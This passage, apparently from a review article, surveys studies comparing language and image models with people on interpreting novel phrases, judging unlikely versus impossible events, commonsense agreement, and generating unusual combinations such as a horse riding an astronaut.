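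They wrote a program that stored people's answers for the 279 most common pairs and predicted answers for any other pair from up to five similar ones. They also gave 96 of the pairs to 143 people, who said whether they could think of a helpful analogy and, if so, used it to answer. People found an analogy 56.4% of the time. The table compares the results with the original answers, which people gave without instructions on how to reason.

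| | Average divergence on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Analogy program | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.17 |
| People using analogies | 0.14 |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because the 96 pairs were ones on which the original participants had largely agreed.

Analogies worked for most pairs but were misleading for a few. An obvious analogy for "homemade money" is homemade cookies, which are certainly cookies. People who used analogies were much more willing than the original participants to accept homemade money as money. Nobody could find an analogy for "fake impression". Ross and colleagues conclude that the original participants must have combined the words' meanings in at least some cases. The evidence for any one pair is weak, since each had at most 12 answers and no individual difference was statistically significant.

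Llama 3 70B also seemed to use something other than analogy. It matched people more closely than the program did, and the program's errors accounted for at most 16% of the variation in the model's errors. But the program had only 279 stored pairs to draw on, with just one containing "knockoff" and none containing "unimportant", whereas a language model is trained on a vast number of phrases. The result is therefore stronger evidence against analogy from a small set of examples than against analogy in general.

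It is also hard to tell whether people used an analogy to interpret a phrase. One person gave "wrong interpretation" as an analogy for "false impression", but the researchers point out that this person may have worked out what "false impression" meant first and then looked for a phrase with a similar meaning.

### Properties of a peeled apple

Questions about fake watches test only whether the noun still applies. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests other properties that a combination can gain or lose. An emergent property belongs to the combination but to none of its parts, as when an apple on a toothpick is unstable. A cancelled property belongs to a part but is lost in the combination, such as the redness of an apple that has been peeled. The paper's collection has 12,315 items, many drawn from comparisons in books and other texts, such as "as unstable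 as an apple on a toothpick".

The score for an emergent property is based on how strongly the property applies to the whole phrase, minus how strongly it applies to whichever part has it more. If "unstable" rates 90 for the apple on the toothpick, 20 for an apple and 30 for a toothpick, the score is 60. "Delicious" would score close to zero, because apples are already delicious. For cancelled properties, the subtraction is reversed. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the ratings.

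The table shows average scores on three tasks. In the third, the model or person received a noun and a property and had to add a word to the noun to give it that property. For "apple" and "rare", a good answer is "blue apple".

| | Name an emergent property | Name a cancelled property | Complete a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
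| o1 (December 2024) | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| People | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |

People did best at finding emergent properties and completing phrases, but o1 was clearly better than people at naming cancelled properties. When models failed to find an emergent property, they usually chose a property that fitted the phrase but already belonged to one of its parts.

The human scores come from only five students, and Song and colleagues used the best result when more than one student had answered the same questions. GPT-4o also rated its own answers. On a sample of 30 items per task, human judges scored people higher than GPT-4o on all three tasks, including cancelled properties (52.6 against 43.9).

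The models could often produce better answers than the ones they gave first. When the researchers kept only the best of five attempts, o1's score for emergent properties rose from 43.5 to 60.9, well above the human score. Choosing the best of five would raise anyone's score, but an increase this large suggests that o1 struggled partly with selecting good ideas from those it could generate.

GPT-4o was also poor at identifying where a property came from. It chose the right type for 56.4% of items, compared with 81% for the majority answer of a group of people. It mislabelled 59.6% of the properties that came from one of the phrase's parts as emergent. It did much better on the simpler question of whether the phrase had the property at all, with an accuracy of about 83%. However, the distinctions between the types are rather blurred, and the people who originally labelled the items often disagreed.

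### Stew skillets and chocolate crocodiles

Some earlier studies tested GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of the early 2020s, on pairs of nouns. These are harder in one respect, because the reader has to infer how the nouns are related. A birthday cake is for a birthday, but a chocolate cake is made with chocolate.

People interpret new noun compounds in fairly predictable ways. They tend to explain a manufactured object by how it is made or used, so a stew skillet is for cooking stew. They tend to explain a natural thing by an essential property, so a swamp squash grows in swamps. Li, Carlson and Potts (2022), in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, asked GPT-3 to explain 38 compounds from an earlier experiment on people. They sorted its explanations by type and compared the proportions with those in people's explanations. The correlation was 0.93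 at the best setting.

Li and colleagues then replaced the nouns with random strings of letters. The model might learn that a "gmtomflxri" is a tropical yellow fruit and a "putrlv" is a piece of furniture, and then have to explain what a "gmtomflxri putrlv" is. The correlation with people fell to 0.105. Even at the best setting, about a third of the answers were unusable, often because GPT-3 had reversed the two parts and described a banana table as a kind of banana. They suspect that GPT-3's earlier success came from familiarity with particular words rather than from a grasp of the difference between manufactured and natural things.

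That is plausible, but people never took the test with random strings, so the figure of 0.105 compares GPT-3's answers about random strings with people's answers about ordinary words. People too might become less consistent if they had to keep track of strings such as "gmtomflxri".

*From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (Coil and Shwartz, 2023) reports that a 2022 version of GPT-3 explained familiar compounds acceptably 95.6% of the time. On 105 rare or new compounds, GPT-3 scored 83.8% and people scored 73.3%. This is weak evidence that GPT-3 was better than people, because the people were crowd workers who earned 12 cents per compound and so had little reason to think for long. The judges also rejected some of their reasonable answers.

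GPT-3 also made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to write. It once described a chocolate crocodile as a large, aggressive reptile from Africa, without mentioning chocolate. Coil and Shwartz checked how much of its wording also appeared in C4, a corpus of web text. Correct answers shared more wording with C4 than incorrect ones did for familiar compounds, but less for new ones. Reusing familiar wording seems to have helped when a definition already existed and hurt when the model had to work one out.

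### Lucky grandmothers and pregnant republics

The compounds in that test made sense to the researchers, but many new phrases make no sense. In *Language use is only sparsely compositional* (Sathe, Fedorenko and Zaslavsky, 2024), 1,000 people rated about 10,000 adjective-noun pairs from 1 ("doesn't make any sense") to 7 ("makes perfect sense"). The pairs were absent or very rare in a collection of 385 million words of American English.

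| Phrase | Average rating |
|---|---|
| pregnant republic | 1.00 |
| yellow certainty | 1.00 |
| native subscription | 1.75 |
| twin recycling | 2.87 |
| amazing emperor | 7.00 |
| lucky grandmother | 7.00 |

People rated most pairs low and agreed closely about which ones made sense. When the researchers randomly split the participants into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.99.

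Sathe and colleagues compared people's ratings with probabilities from seven language models, ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to MPT-30B (2023). They measured the probability each model assigned to the noun after a short prompt ending in the adjective. No model's ranking of the pairs accounted for more than 10% of the variation in people's ranking.

This result shows that a model's next-word probabilities are a poor guide to whether a phrase makes sense, but it does not rule out that the models could judge this in a better way. "Grandmother" is unlikely after "lucky" because many other words could follow, even though "lucky grandmother" makes sense. The researchers asked people directly whether each phrase made sense but did not ask the models, though they suggest trying this. Researchers have tested in more detail whether models can judge the plausibility of whole events.

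### How new the new phrases were

"Lucky grandmother" also shows that a phrase can be missing from a collection of text without being new, since many people have surely said or written it. English has too many possible phrases for any collection to contain all the sensible ones. The adjectives and nouns in the American collection could form 69 billion pairs, but only 4.4 million of these occur in it. If writers had combined the same words at random, keeping each word as common as it was, the collection would have contained about 8.9 million different pairs. People repeat familiar combinations, so any given sample leaves out many sensible ones.

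A search for an exact phrase can also miss closely related text. A model that was never trained on the phrase "counterfeit scarf" might have been trained on text about "counterfeit silk scarves" or a scarf that "turned out to be a fake". C4 is also only a proxy for the training data of the models in these studies, so a phrase missing from C4 could still have been in that data. Some of Coil and Shwartz's rare compounds could occur as many as 250 times in C4.

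These problems do not greatly weaken the finding that models did not do measurably worse on the 180 absent pairs than on common ones. Even if some of the absent pairs did appear in the training data, they appeared far less often than the common pairs, so a model that relied on memorised answers should have done worse on them.

The most recent model in any of these comparisons is o1, from December 2024, so none of the scores describes the models of 2026. Repeating the old tests would not settle how those newer models compare with people. Ross and colleagues could be confident that no model had trained on their human ratings, because the ratings were unpublished when the models were trained. The ratings have since become public, so a model trained in 2026 may have trained on them.

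## Telling unlikely events from impossible ones

A language model's probability for the word "grandmother" after "lucky" is a poor measure of whether the phrase makes sense, partly because the probability also depends on how common the words are. Researchers reduce this problem by using minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in only one respect, and checking which sentence the model gives a higher probability.

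### The laptop that bought the teacher

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both contain the same words, so neither has an advantage from containing commoner ones. For a model that reads from left to right, the score of a sentence with words w1, w2, w3 and so on is

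score = log P(w1) + log P(w2 | w1) + log P(w3 | w1, w2) + …

Each term is the log of the probability the model assigns to a word given the words before it. The model gets a pair right if it scores the more plausible sentence higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers tested five models trained only to predict words, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. People rated how plausible the same sentences were on a scale from 1 to 7.

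| Type of pair | Less plausible sentence | Models correct (%) | People correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| possible or impossible | The laptop bought the teacher | 93–98 | 100 |
| likely or unlikely, object changed | The actor won the battle | 86–93 | 99 |
| likely or unlikely, roles swapped (38 pairs) | The criminal is arresting the cop | 79–89 | 100 |
| likely or unlikely, roles swapped (129 pairs) | The boy tutored the nanny | 74–84 | 95 |

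The human figures slightly overstate how well people do, because they come from average ratings, which hide individual mistakes, and because the researchers excluded anyone who didn't rate the possible events in the first row clearly above the impossible ones.

Some of the models' errors are also understandable. People's ratings for the two sentences were much closer in the last row than in the first, and a few of the researchers' labels were doubtful. For example, people thought it slightly more plausible that a dentist would assist an orderly than the reverse. But people rated cops arresting criminals and criminals arresting cops about as far apart as possible and impossible purchases, and each model still got between four and eight of those 38 pairs wrong.

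Kauf and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. First, a model can learn from the many sentences about buying that a buyer has to be a person or at least something alive, but judging who usually tutors whom takes more specific knowledge. Second, people write about unusual events more than ordinary ones, because readers already know about those, so text makes unlikely events look more common than they are. Impossible events hardly appear in text.

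Comparing scores across different pairs is much less informative. If a sentence scored high, its reversed version usually did too, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. Replacing words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", also changed the models' scores far more than it changed people's ratings.

### Baking a cake inside a sigh

"The laptop bought the teacher" is impossible, but a cartoonist could draw it. Descriptions like "sliced fire" are harder to make sense of at all. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) call such events inconceivable and test whether people and models distinguish them from impossible ones. They wrote 70 phrases, each with four endings. In one experiment, 149 people sorted the completed phrases into four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable events. In another, 50 people rated how likely each event was.

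| Category | Baking a cake inside… | People who chose this category (%) | Average likelihood (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| probable | an oven | 96 | 92.2 |
| improbable | an airfryer | 55 | 45.6 |
| impossible | a freezer | 63 | 5.0 |
| inconceivable | a sigh | 83 | 4.2 |

The percentages and ratings are averages over all 70 phrases. People mostly distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones, yet rated both as having almost no chance of happening. Hu and colleagues think people may be noticing a different kind of failure, as when someone asks a calculator for the square root of a dog. The ratings can't show whether this is right, because a slider leaves little room for fine distinctions near zero. Earlier studies found that people do rank impossible feats by difficulty, and consider it easier, for example, to levitate a feather by thought than a rock.

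The researchers then measured how unexpected each ending was to five models, from a small GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion adjustable connections. The measure is called surprisal:

surprisal = −log P(ending | beginning).

In all five models, average surprisal was lowest for probable endings and rose through improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. Word rarity doesn't explain the increase, because the inconceivable endings were more common in text than the others. A program that relied on word-sequence counts from a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) could not separate the four categories.

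So these models distinguished probable from improbable events, which Kauf's models had often failed to do. Hu and colleagues suggest that physical facts about ovens and ice are clearer than social facts about nannies and actors. The tests also differ in difficulty, because "ice" is a very familiar ending for "chilling a drink using", while a swapped sentence lacks such a cue. The analysis adjusted for how common each ending was but not for how closely it was related to the rest of the phrase. "Oven" is more closely related to baking than "sigh" is, so a model could get some of the order right from relatedness alone.

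### A parking ticket from the brake

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separated possibility from relatedness using sentences from earlier experiments on people. Each sentence had several endings. One sentence begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…"

| Ending | Possible? | Related to the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes |
| patient | yes, but unusual | yes |
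| guest | yes, but unusual | no |
| medication | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no |

Researchers tested 35 models from about ten families, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral, on 154 pairs of English sentences for each comparison and 57 pairs of Mandarin ones. The models did well when the possible ending was typical, as with "doctor" against "stamp". They did worse when the possible ending was unusual, and worse still when the impossible ending was related to the topic.

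The hardest comparison was "guest" against "medication", where relatedness favours the wrong answer. Every model tested on it performed at or below chance. For example, models gave a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "explorer".

Larger models did no better on this comparison. Michaelov and colleagues tracked a model called Pythia through training at ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion adjustable connections. The models generally improved with training on the other comparisons, and the largest finished with the highest scores, but accuracy on this one never rose above chance and fell slightly in the larger models as training went on. A model that learns more about which words belong together may become more likely to choose "brake".

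Other kinds of impossibility may produce different results, because all the impossible sentences gave a lifeless thing a role that needs a living one. Word frequency also affected accuracy. "By the brake" could be the start of "by the brake inspector", although the researchers put a full stop after each sentence to discourage that reading.

It is also unclear how to compare models fairly with people. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about a visit to an art museum and a wait "in a long…". Neither "painting" nor "toothbrush" can finish the sentence, but readers were more prepared for "painting". This suggests that people also expect related words while reading, and reject the impossible ones when they think about the whole sentence. Because a model's probabilities are predictions, Kauf and colleagues suggest comparing them with how long people take to read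 a sentence instead of with people's judgements.

### Reading the model's internal state

A model produces a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, at each word of a sentence it processes. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked in these hidden states for the missing distinction between unlikely and impossible events.

They gave a model pairs of sentences from *Shades of Zero*, such as one about chilling a drink with ice and one about chilling it with fire. For each sentence they recorded the internal state at the final full stop. They subtracted one state from the other and averaged the differences over all the pairs:

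v = average of (state for the probable sentence − state for the impossible one).

The result, v, is a direction in the space of internal states. To classify a new pair of sentences, they measured how far each sentence's state lay along v and labelled the one further along as probable. They made a separate direction for each pair of categories, then tested the directions on other collections of sentences, including those Kauf and Michaelov had used.

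In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probabilities on every distinction tested. They also reliably separated the hard pairs, which had an unrelated possible word and a related impossible one, and on which sentence probabilities were systematically wrong. Results for smaller models were mixed. The studies name the categories differently. Kauf and Michaelov call a laptop buying a teacher impossible, while Lepori calls it inconceivable because it breaks a requirement of the verb.

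Internal states can contain a distinction that probabilities fail to show because a probability combines many things in one number. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that a state had two numbers, one for how related a word is to the topic and one for whether the event is possible, and that

score = 3 × relatedness + possibility.

If "explorer" has a relatedness of 0.2 and a possibility of 1, its score is 1.6. If "brake" has a relatedness of 0.9 and a possibility of 0, its score is 2.7. The impossible sentence gets the higher score, even though the possibility values separate the two perfectly. In real models the score also reflects grammar, style and word frequency, which all help to predict text.

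Timing probably matters too. A left-to-right model calculates the probability of "brake" from its state at "the", before it has processed "brake". Lepori and colleagues read the state at the full stop, after the model had processed the whole sentence. That state can reflect how odd the event is, but that information can affect only the probability of the full stop and of whatever follows.

Two other studies suggest that models represent grammar and plausibility fairly separately. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that detectors of grammatical errors lost only about one percentage point of accuracy when the sentences were implausible. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a similar detector was better than sentence probabilities at judging grammar but worse at judging plausibility.

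Finding a direction with labelled examples shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Lepori and colleagues therefore added multiples of the directions to the internal states of two small models while the models generated text. One model normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". After a push towards the impossible, its continuations included "video game" and "snake". The results are encouraging but preliminary, because some of the output was garbled and the other model still wrote about hitting a ball with a bat after a push towards the inconceivable. The researchers also compared the results only with normal output, so some of the strangeness might come from disturbing the model at all, whatever the direction.

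It is also unclear what the directions represent. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) found that a model's internal state contained a signal for coherent sentences before the model answered, but warns that such a signal might reflect any violated expectation rather than impossibility in particular.

### Five hours, five days and five years

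The directions also captured some of the disagreement among people. Lepori and colleagues used an event's position along three of these directions to predict what share of people would call it possible. The predictions below come from Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters.

| Event | Predicted from internal states (%) | Predicted from sentence probability (%) | People who said "possible" (%) |
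|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94 | 59 | 100 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67 | 63 | 53 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25 | 60 | 5 |
| clean a car | 99 | 70 | 100 |
| clean a road | 94 | 62 | 97 |
| clean a cloud | 9 | 57 | 5 |

The predictions from sentence probability hardly change between five hours and five years. These examples were chosen for illustration, but internal states also gave better predictions across all three sets of human answers. A statistical formula, fitted to people's answers about other events, turned the positions into percentages. It used three numbers per sentence for internal states and one for sentence probability. The extra numbers are an advantage, but they don't fully explain the better predictions, because three numbers taken from random directions gave worse ones.

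### Who ran away from the reporters

People also use plausibility to choose between two readings of the same sentence. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested this with 40 Turkish sentences like "The bodyguard of the fashion model who ran away from reporters was very strong". Either person could have run away, but the fashion model was more likely to have done so. In other sentences, the other noun was more likely. Plausibility strongly shifted the choices of 86 Turkish speakers toward the more plausible reading.

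Karakaş then compared the probabilities that three language models assigned to continuations expressing each reading. Plausibility had a weak or inconsistent effect, sometimes the opposite of the expected one. The paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", is too broad for this evidence, because two of the three models were small and the test relied on probabilities, which can fail to reflect what a model's internal states contain. The result is still useful because both readings were possible, so a model could not succeed just by rejecting an absurd one.

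### How much people agree about common sense

All these comparisons need a human standard, but people don't always agree on one. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used 4,407 statements from sources such as news, campaign emails, books of aphorisms and collections made for AI research. It drew on answers from 2,046 people in the United States. Each person rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. For example, nearly half of those asked about "Eighty percent of success is showing up" disagreed with it.

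The researchers gave each statement a score for how far it was common sense. If d is the share of people who agree with it and a is the share who correctly predict the majority's view, then

score = √(2 × |d − ½| × a).

For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected most others to agree, which gives a score of 0.83. A statement that splits people evenly scores 0, however well they predict one another's answers. Facts scored about 0.09 higher than opinions, and statements about the physical world scored higher than those about social life.

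When Nguyen and colleagues split the participants into two random halves, the statements' scores in the two halves correlated at only 0.60, far below the near-perfect agreement that Sathe and colleagues found on new phrases. Chance had a large effect on this figure because each half had only about a dozen answers per statement, so the split votes on individual statements are better evidence of disagreement.

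The study also scored 35 language models on how often they agreed with the majority and predicted its view. Twenty-five scored below the median person, and the best scored higher than 64.5% of people. A low score doesn't always show a lack of common sense, because people also lose points for sensible minority opinions, such as that success takes more than showing up.

A single standard therefore works well for some questions and badly for others. Brakes obviously don't issue parking tickets, so human disagreement can't excuse the models' errors on those pairs. Disagreement matters much more for improbable events. In *Shades of Zero*, 36% of answers classed the "improbable" events as probable, and some of those answers would be reasonable, for example from people who own air fryers. For such cases, a model that reproduces the spread of people's answers is closer to human judgement than one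 that always gives the researchers' label.

*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. It used 30 sets of four sentences, and the sentences in each set differed only in who performed an action. In one set, a goalkeeper, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a football on the pitch with their hands. Eight student researchers in the psychology of language rated each sentence on a four-point scale from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did the same, with detailed instructions and time to reason before answering.

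The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.529 between two people and 0.530 between GPT-5.1 and a person. Of the six models they tried, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed their test of whether a model can stand in for a human judge.

This result is much more favourable than those based on sentence probabilities, but the models are newer and the task is different, so it's unclear which change made the difference. The best model was still right only 57% of the time on borderline events, meant to be somewhat implausible, like the hockey player's catch. People's ratings also varied most on these events, so some of the model's errors may be answers a reasonable person would also have given.

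## Recognising and generating images of unusual combinations

A system that labels photographs can use the picture to check whether an unusual combination is really there, which a reader of sentences cannot do. It still needs some expectations about which combinations are plausible, because otherwise it has to treat every possible pairing of words as equally likely.

### Twenty-eight thousand labels

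A standard test uses MIT-States, a collection of about 53,000 photographs, each labelled with a state and an object, such as "sliced tomato". Its 115 states and 245 objects make 28,175 possible pairs. Systems train on photographs of 1,262 pairs and are then tested on both those pairs and 400 held-out ones. Researchers used to give the system the list of held-out pairs, so it had only 1,662 labels to choose from.

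Mancini, Naeem and colleagues (2021), in *Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, made systems choose from all 28,175 pairs. One of their systems recognised 24.6% of photographs of held-out pairs when it had a shorter list, but only 5.5% when it had the full one. Its wrong answers included "molten chicken" and "mossy bear".

Mancini and colleagues discounted such pairs by assuming that similar objects can be in similar states. Suppose the training photographs show wet dogs, ripe tomatoes, small cats and old cats, but no wet cats or ripe cats. The feasibility of a new pair is the average of two similarities, one between the object and the most similar object seen in that state, and the other between the state and the most similar state seen with that object. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

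| | Most similar object seen in that state | Most similar state seen with a cat | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **wet cat** | dog, 0.8 | small, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **ripe cat** | tomato, 0.1 | old, 0.3 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the system would keep "wet cat" as a possible label and delete "ripe cat".

With feasibility scores, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 5.5% to 10.0%, but most of this gain came from treating every unseen pair as a possible wrong answer during training. On a separate set of photographs, this change alone raised accuracy from 6.0% to 10.0%. Using the feasibility scores in training raised it to 11.0%, and deleting the lowest-scoring pairs raised it to 11.2%.

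The feasibility scores contain useful information. Deleting the less feasible half of the unseen pairs from the original system's options raised its accuracy from 6.0% to 6.9%, while deleting the more feasible half lowered it to 0.1%.

Karthik, Mancini and Akata (2022), in *KG-SP*, used ConceptNet, a large public network of links between words and phrases, to judge which pairs are feasible. For "wet cat", their system looks up how closely "wet" is related to "cat" in ConceptNet and deletes the pair if the score is zero or less. This requires no information about which pairs appeared in training. The filter itself improved results only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.7% in one comparison.

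### Standing dogs and dark fire

Both methods measure how closely words or things are associated, which is only a rough guide to what is possible. With ConceptNet, pairs like "painted paint" and "muddy mud" scored highest, and "grimy balloon" and "thin garage" were among the lowest. The 2021 method ranked "standing dog" and "cloudy gemstone" among the least feasible pairs, although dogs often stand and many gemstones are cloudy.

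If a filter deletes the label "standing dog", the system will give even a sharp, well-lit picture of a standing dog some other label. Partly because of this risk, Mancini and colleagues also used the scores as a graded penalty during training. This makes an unlikely label harder to choose, but a clear picture can still outweigh the penalty.

*Feasibility with Language Models for Open-World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Kim, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured how often filters make this mistake. It compared the two earlier kinds of filter with one that queries Vicuna, a small language model from 2023. The table gives results for MIT-States and for C-GQA, a collection with fewer photographs but 278,362 possible pairs.

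| Source of feasibility | MIT-States: real held-out pairs kept (%) | MIT-States: other pairs deleted (%) | C-GQA: real held-out pairs kept (%) | C-GQA: other pairs deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | 51.7 | 93.2 | 40.0 | 98.5 |
| ConceptNet | 52.0 | 92.5 | 26.3 | 91.7 |
| Language model | 64.7 | 86.1 | 70.9 | 89.2 |

On MIT-States, the two earlier filters deleted nearly half of the real held-out pairs before the system processed any images. The language model kept more of them but still deleted about a third. It also deleted fewer of the other pairs, which may not be a fault, because those pairs are the ones with no photographs in the collection, and some of them could easily exist.

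The language model needed help with combinations such as "dark fire". When the researchers asked whether dark fire exists, the model's answer was no, presumably because fire is bright. But people had given this label to photographs of fire in dark surroundings. The researchers therefore gave the model related pairs from training, such as "dark lightning", and asked whether "dark fire" fitted the list. This time, the answer was yes. The examples showed that "dark" could describe the scene rather than the flames. People make this kind of adjustment when they interpret a new phrase.

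Better filtering had only a modest effect on recognition. For one of the image models that Kim and colleagues tested, accuracy on held-out MIT-States pairs was 14.9% when filtering used word similarity, 13.4% when it used ConceptNet and 16.6% when it used the language model.

More recent systems still use filters. *Learning by Imagining* (2025) uses word similarity to decide which pairs to delete. *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Liu, Li and Niu, 2026) also filters pairs, but its main idea is to estimate what an unseen combination looks like. To estimate sliced bread, the system starts from sliced tomato, subtracts fresh tomato and adds fresh bread. This is the same calculation as the one for the missing café price, and it has the same weakness, because it works only to the extent that slicing changes bread the way it changes a tomato.

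The next table compares this system's score on MIT-States with that of the 2021 system. The score combines accuracy on familiar and held-out pairs, and a perfect system would get 100.

| | Short list of labels | All 28,175 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 system | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 2026 system | 24.3 | 8.3 |

Scores have risen about fivefold in both columns, but the score with all labels is still only about a third of the score with the short list. Part of the rise probably comes from the 2026 system's use of CLIP, because the captioned pictures CLIP was trained on may well have included some of the "held-out" combinations.

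### A horse riding an astronaut

In image generation, the prompt specifies what should appear, so there is no need to filter out unusual combinations. But a generator can still produce the usual combination instead of the one requested.

In 2022, pictures of an astronaut riding a horse became a popular demonstration of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Google's Imagen could draw them too. But when someone asked Imagen for a horse riding an astronaut, all four pictures it produced were wrong. In his May 2022 essay *Horse rides astronaut*, the cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the system could not work out the meaning of a phrase from its words and their order. If so, its success with the astronaut on the horse was doubtful evidence of understanding, because a system that only matched keywords would also draw the more usual arrangement of a person on a horse.

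Other researchers disagreed on Twitter. According to Marcus, Luca Ambrogioni suggested that Imagen had rejected the request because it had acquired some common sense. Gašper Beguš wondered whether Imagen had learned which arrangements of things occur in the world. Joscha Bach joked that it might just have had the wrong training pictures.

Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut by rewording the request. Marcus concluded that the other explanations had all been wrong. He reasoned that since Imagen could draw the scene, the fault had to lie in the connection between language and pictures.

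Neyshabur's result shows that Imagen could draw the scene, but it doesn't rule out a learned prior. Suppose training has made the usual arrangement 50 times as likely as the reverse. If a short request favours the reverse by 10 to 1, the usual arrangement still wins by 5 to 1. If a more explicit request favours the reverse by 200 to 1, the reverse wins by 4 to 1. A system that understood both requests but gave too much weight to its prior would therefore fail on the first and succeed on the second.

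The common-sense explanation has a different problem. People know that horses don't ride astronauts, but they also know that someone who asks for a picture of a horse riding an astronaut probably wants one, and that drawing the astronaut on top would ignore the request.

Marcus admitted that he had no access to Imagen and relied on examples that others had published. In one, Imagen was asked for a red cone on a grey cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. It left out the grey cube and put the red cone on a blue cube. This example fits his explanation better than the horse does, because cubes have no usual colour, which makes the error hard to attribute to a learned prior. In a later essay, Marcus tried the horse and astronaut again with DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini, adding a bowl of cherries. The first attempt failed completely, and it took several rounds of correction to get one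 correct picture out of three.

### Inability and habit

The two explanations predict different failures. A system that cannot combine the parts of a request should fail even when no arrangement of them is more usual than another. A system with too strong a prior for usual arrangements should do well on those requests and fail mainly when the request conflicts with what is usual.

Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for both in *FineGRAIN*. They wrote 25 to 30 requests for each of 27 kinds of difficulty, and people judged whether the pictures were right. The table shows results for three of the five open models they tested.

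| Type of request | Flux (%) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (%) | Stable Diffusion XL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| give each object the right colour | 93 | 97 | 40 |
| put something against an unexpected background | 76 | 69 | 54 |
| arrange objects in space | 50 | 23 | 10 |
| reverse a normal relation | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| draw the right number of several objects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models combined colours and objects almost perfectly but nearly always failed to reverse a normal relation, which is the pattern a strong prior would produce. However, they also did badly at arranging objects and failed completely at counting, where the usual picture is probably less of an obstacle. A weak grasp of arrangement would also make the prior more harmful, because a system that barely registers which of two objects is on top will mostly default to the usual arrangement.

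In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of mostly older models, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue that the models really are unable to combine requirements. Their example is a request for exactly three red apples to the left of a vase with no flowers. If a model met each of three requirements 70% of the time, and the requirements did not interfere, it would meet all three 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Vatsa and colleagues report that models do worse than such calculations predict, so a more realistic figure here would be about 20%. They argue that these models have no mechanism for counting objects one by one. But even this request is partly a test of habit, because vases in photographs usually hold flowers and captions rarely mention what is missing.

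### Worlds with different laws

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two explanations on a larger scale. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that expects food whenever the farmer comes, until the day he comes to kill it. The paper's test, CF-World, contains 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, mostly based on laws that children learn at school at about 11 to 14.

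Each scenario has three requests. For a scenario about gravity, they might go like this:

- **Ordinary:** An apple comes loose from a tree and falls.
- **Altered, outcome stated:** Gravity pulls upwards, so an apple that comes loose flies into the sky.
- **Altered, outcome not stated:** Gravity pulls upwards, and an apple comes loose from a tree.

Two models that can interpret pictures, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro, scored the results from 0 to 1. The table shows Qwen3-VL's scores for some of the 14 image generators. The first four are open models, which anyone can download, and the last three are closed.

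| Image generator | Ordinary | Altered, outcome stated | Altered, outcome not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| BAGEL, with reasoning | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Every model scored lower when the law changed, and most of the drop remained even when the request described the outcome. The models therefore had more trouble drawing a stated outcome than working out the consequences of a new law. The scoring method somewhat exaggerates the drop from ordinary to altered requests. If a model scores below 0.5 on an ordinary request, both altered versions of that request automatically get zero. A model that failed a tenth of the ordinary requests but would have scored 0.5 on every altered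 one would therefore get 0.45 on the altered requests.

These scores don't show which of the two explanations is right. A system that ignored the stated law and drew a typical apple tree would do well on the ordinary request and badly on the others, and so would a system that understood the law but had too strong a prior. The horse and astronaut example has the same problem.

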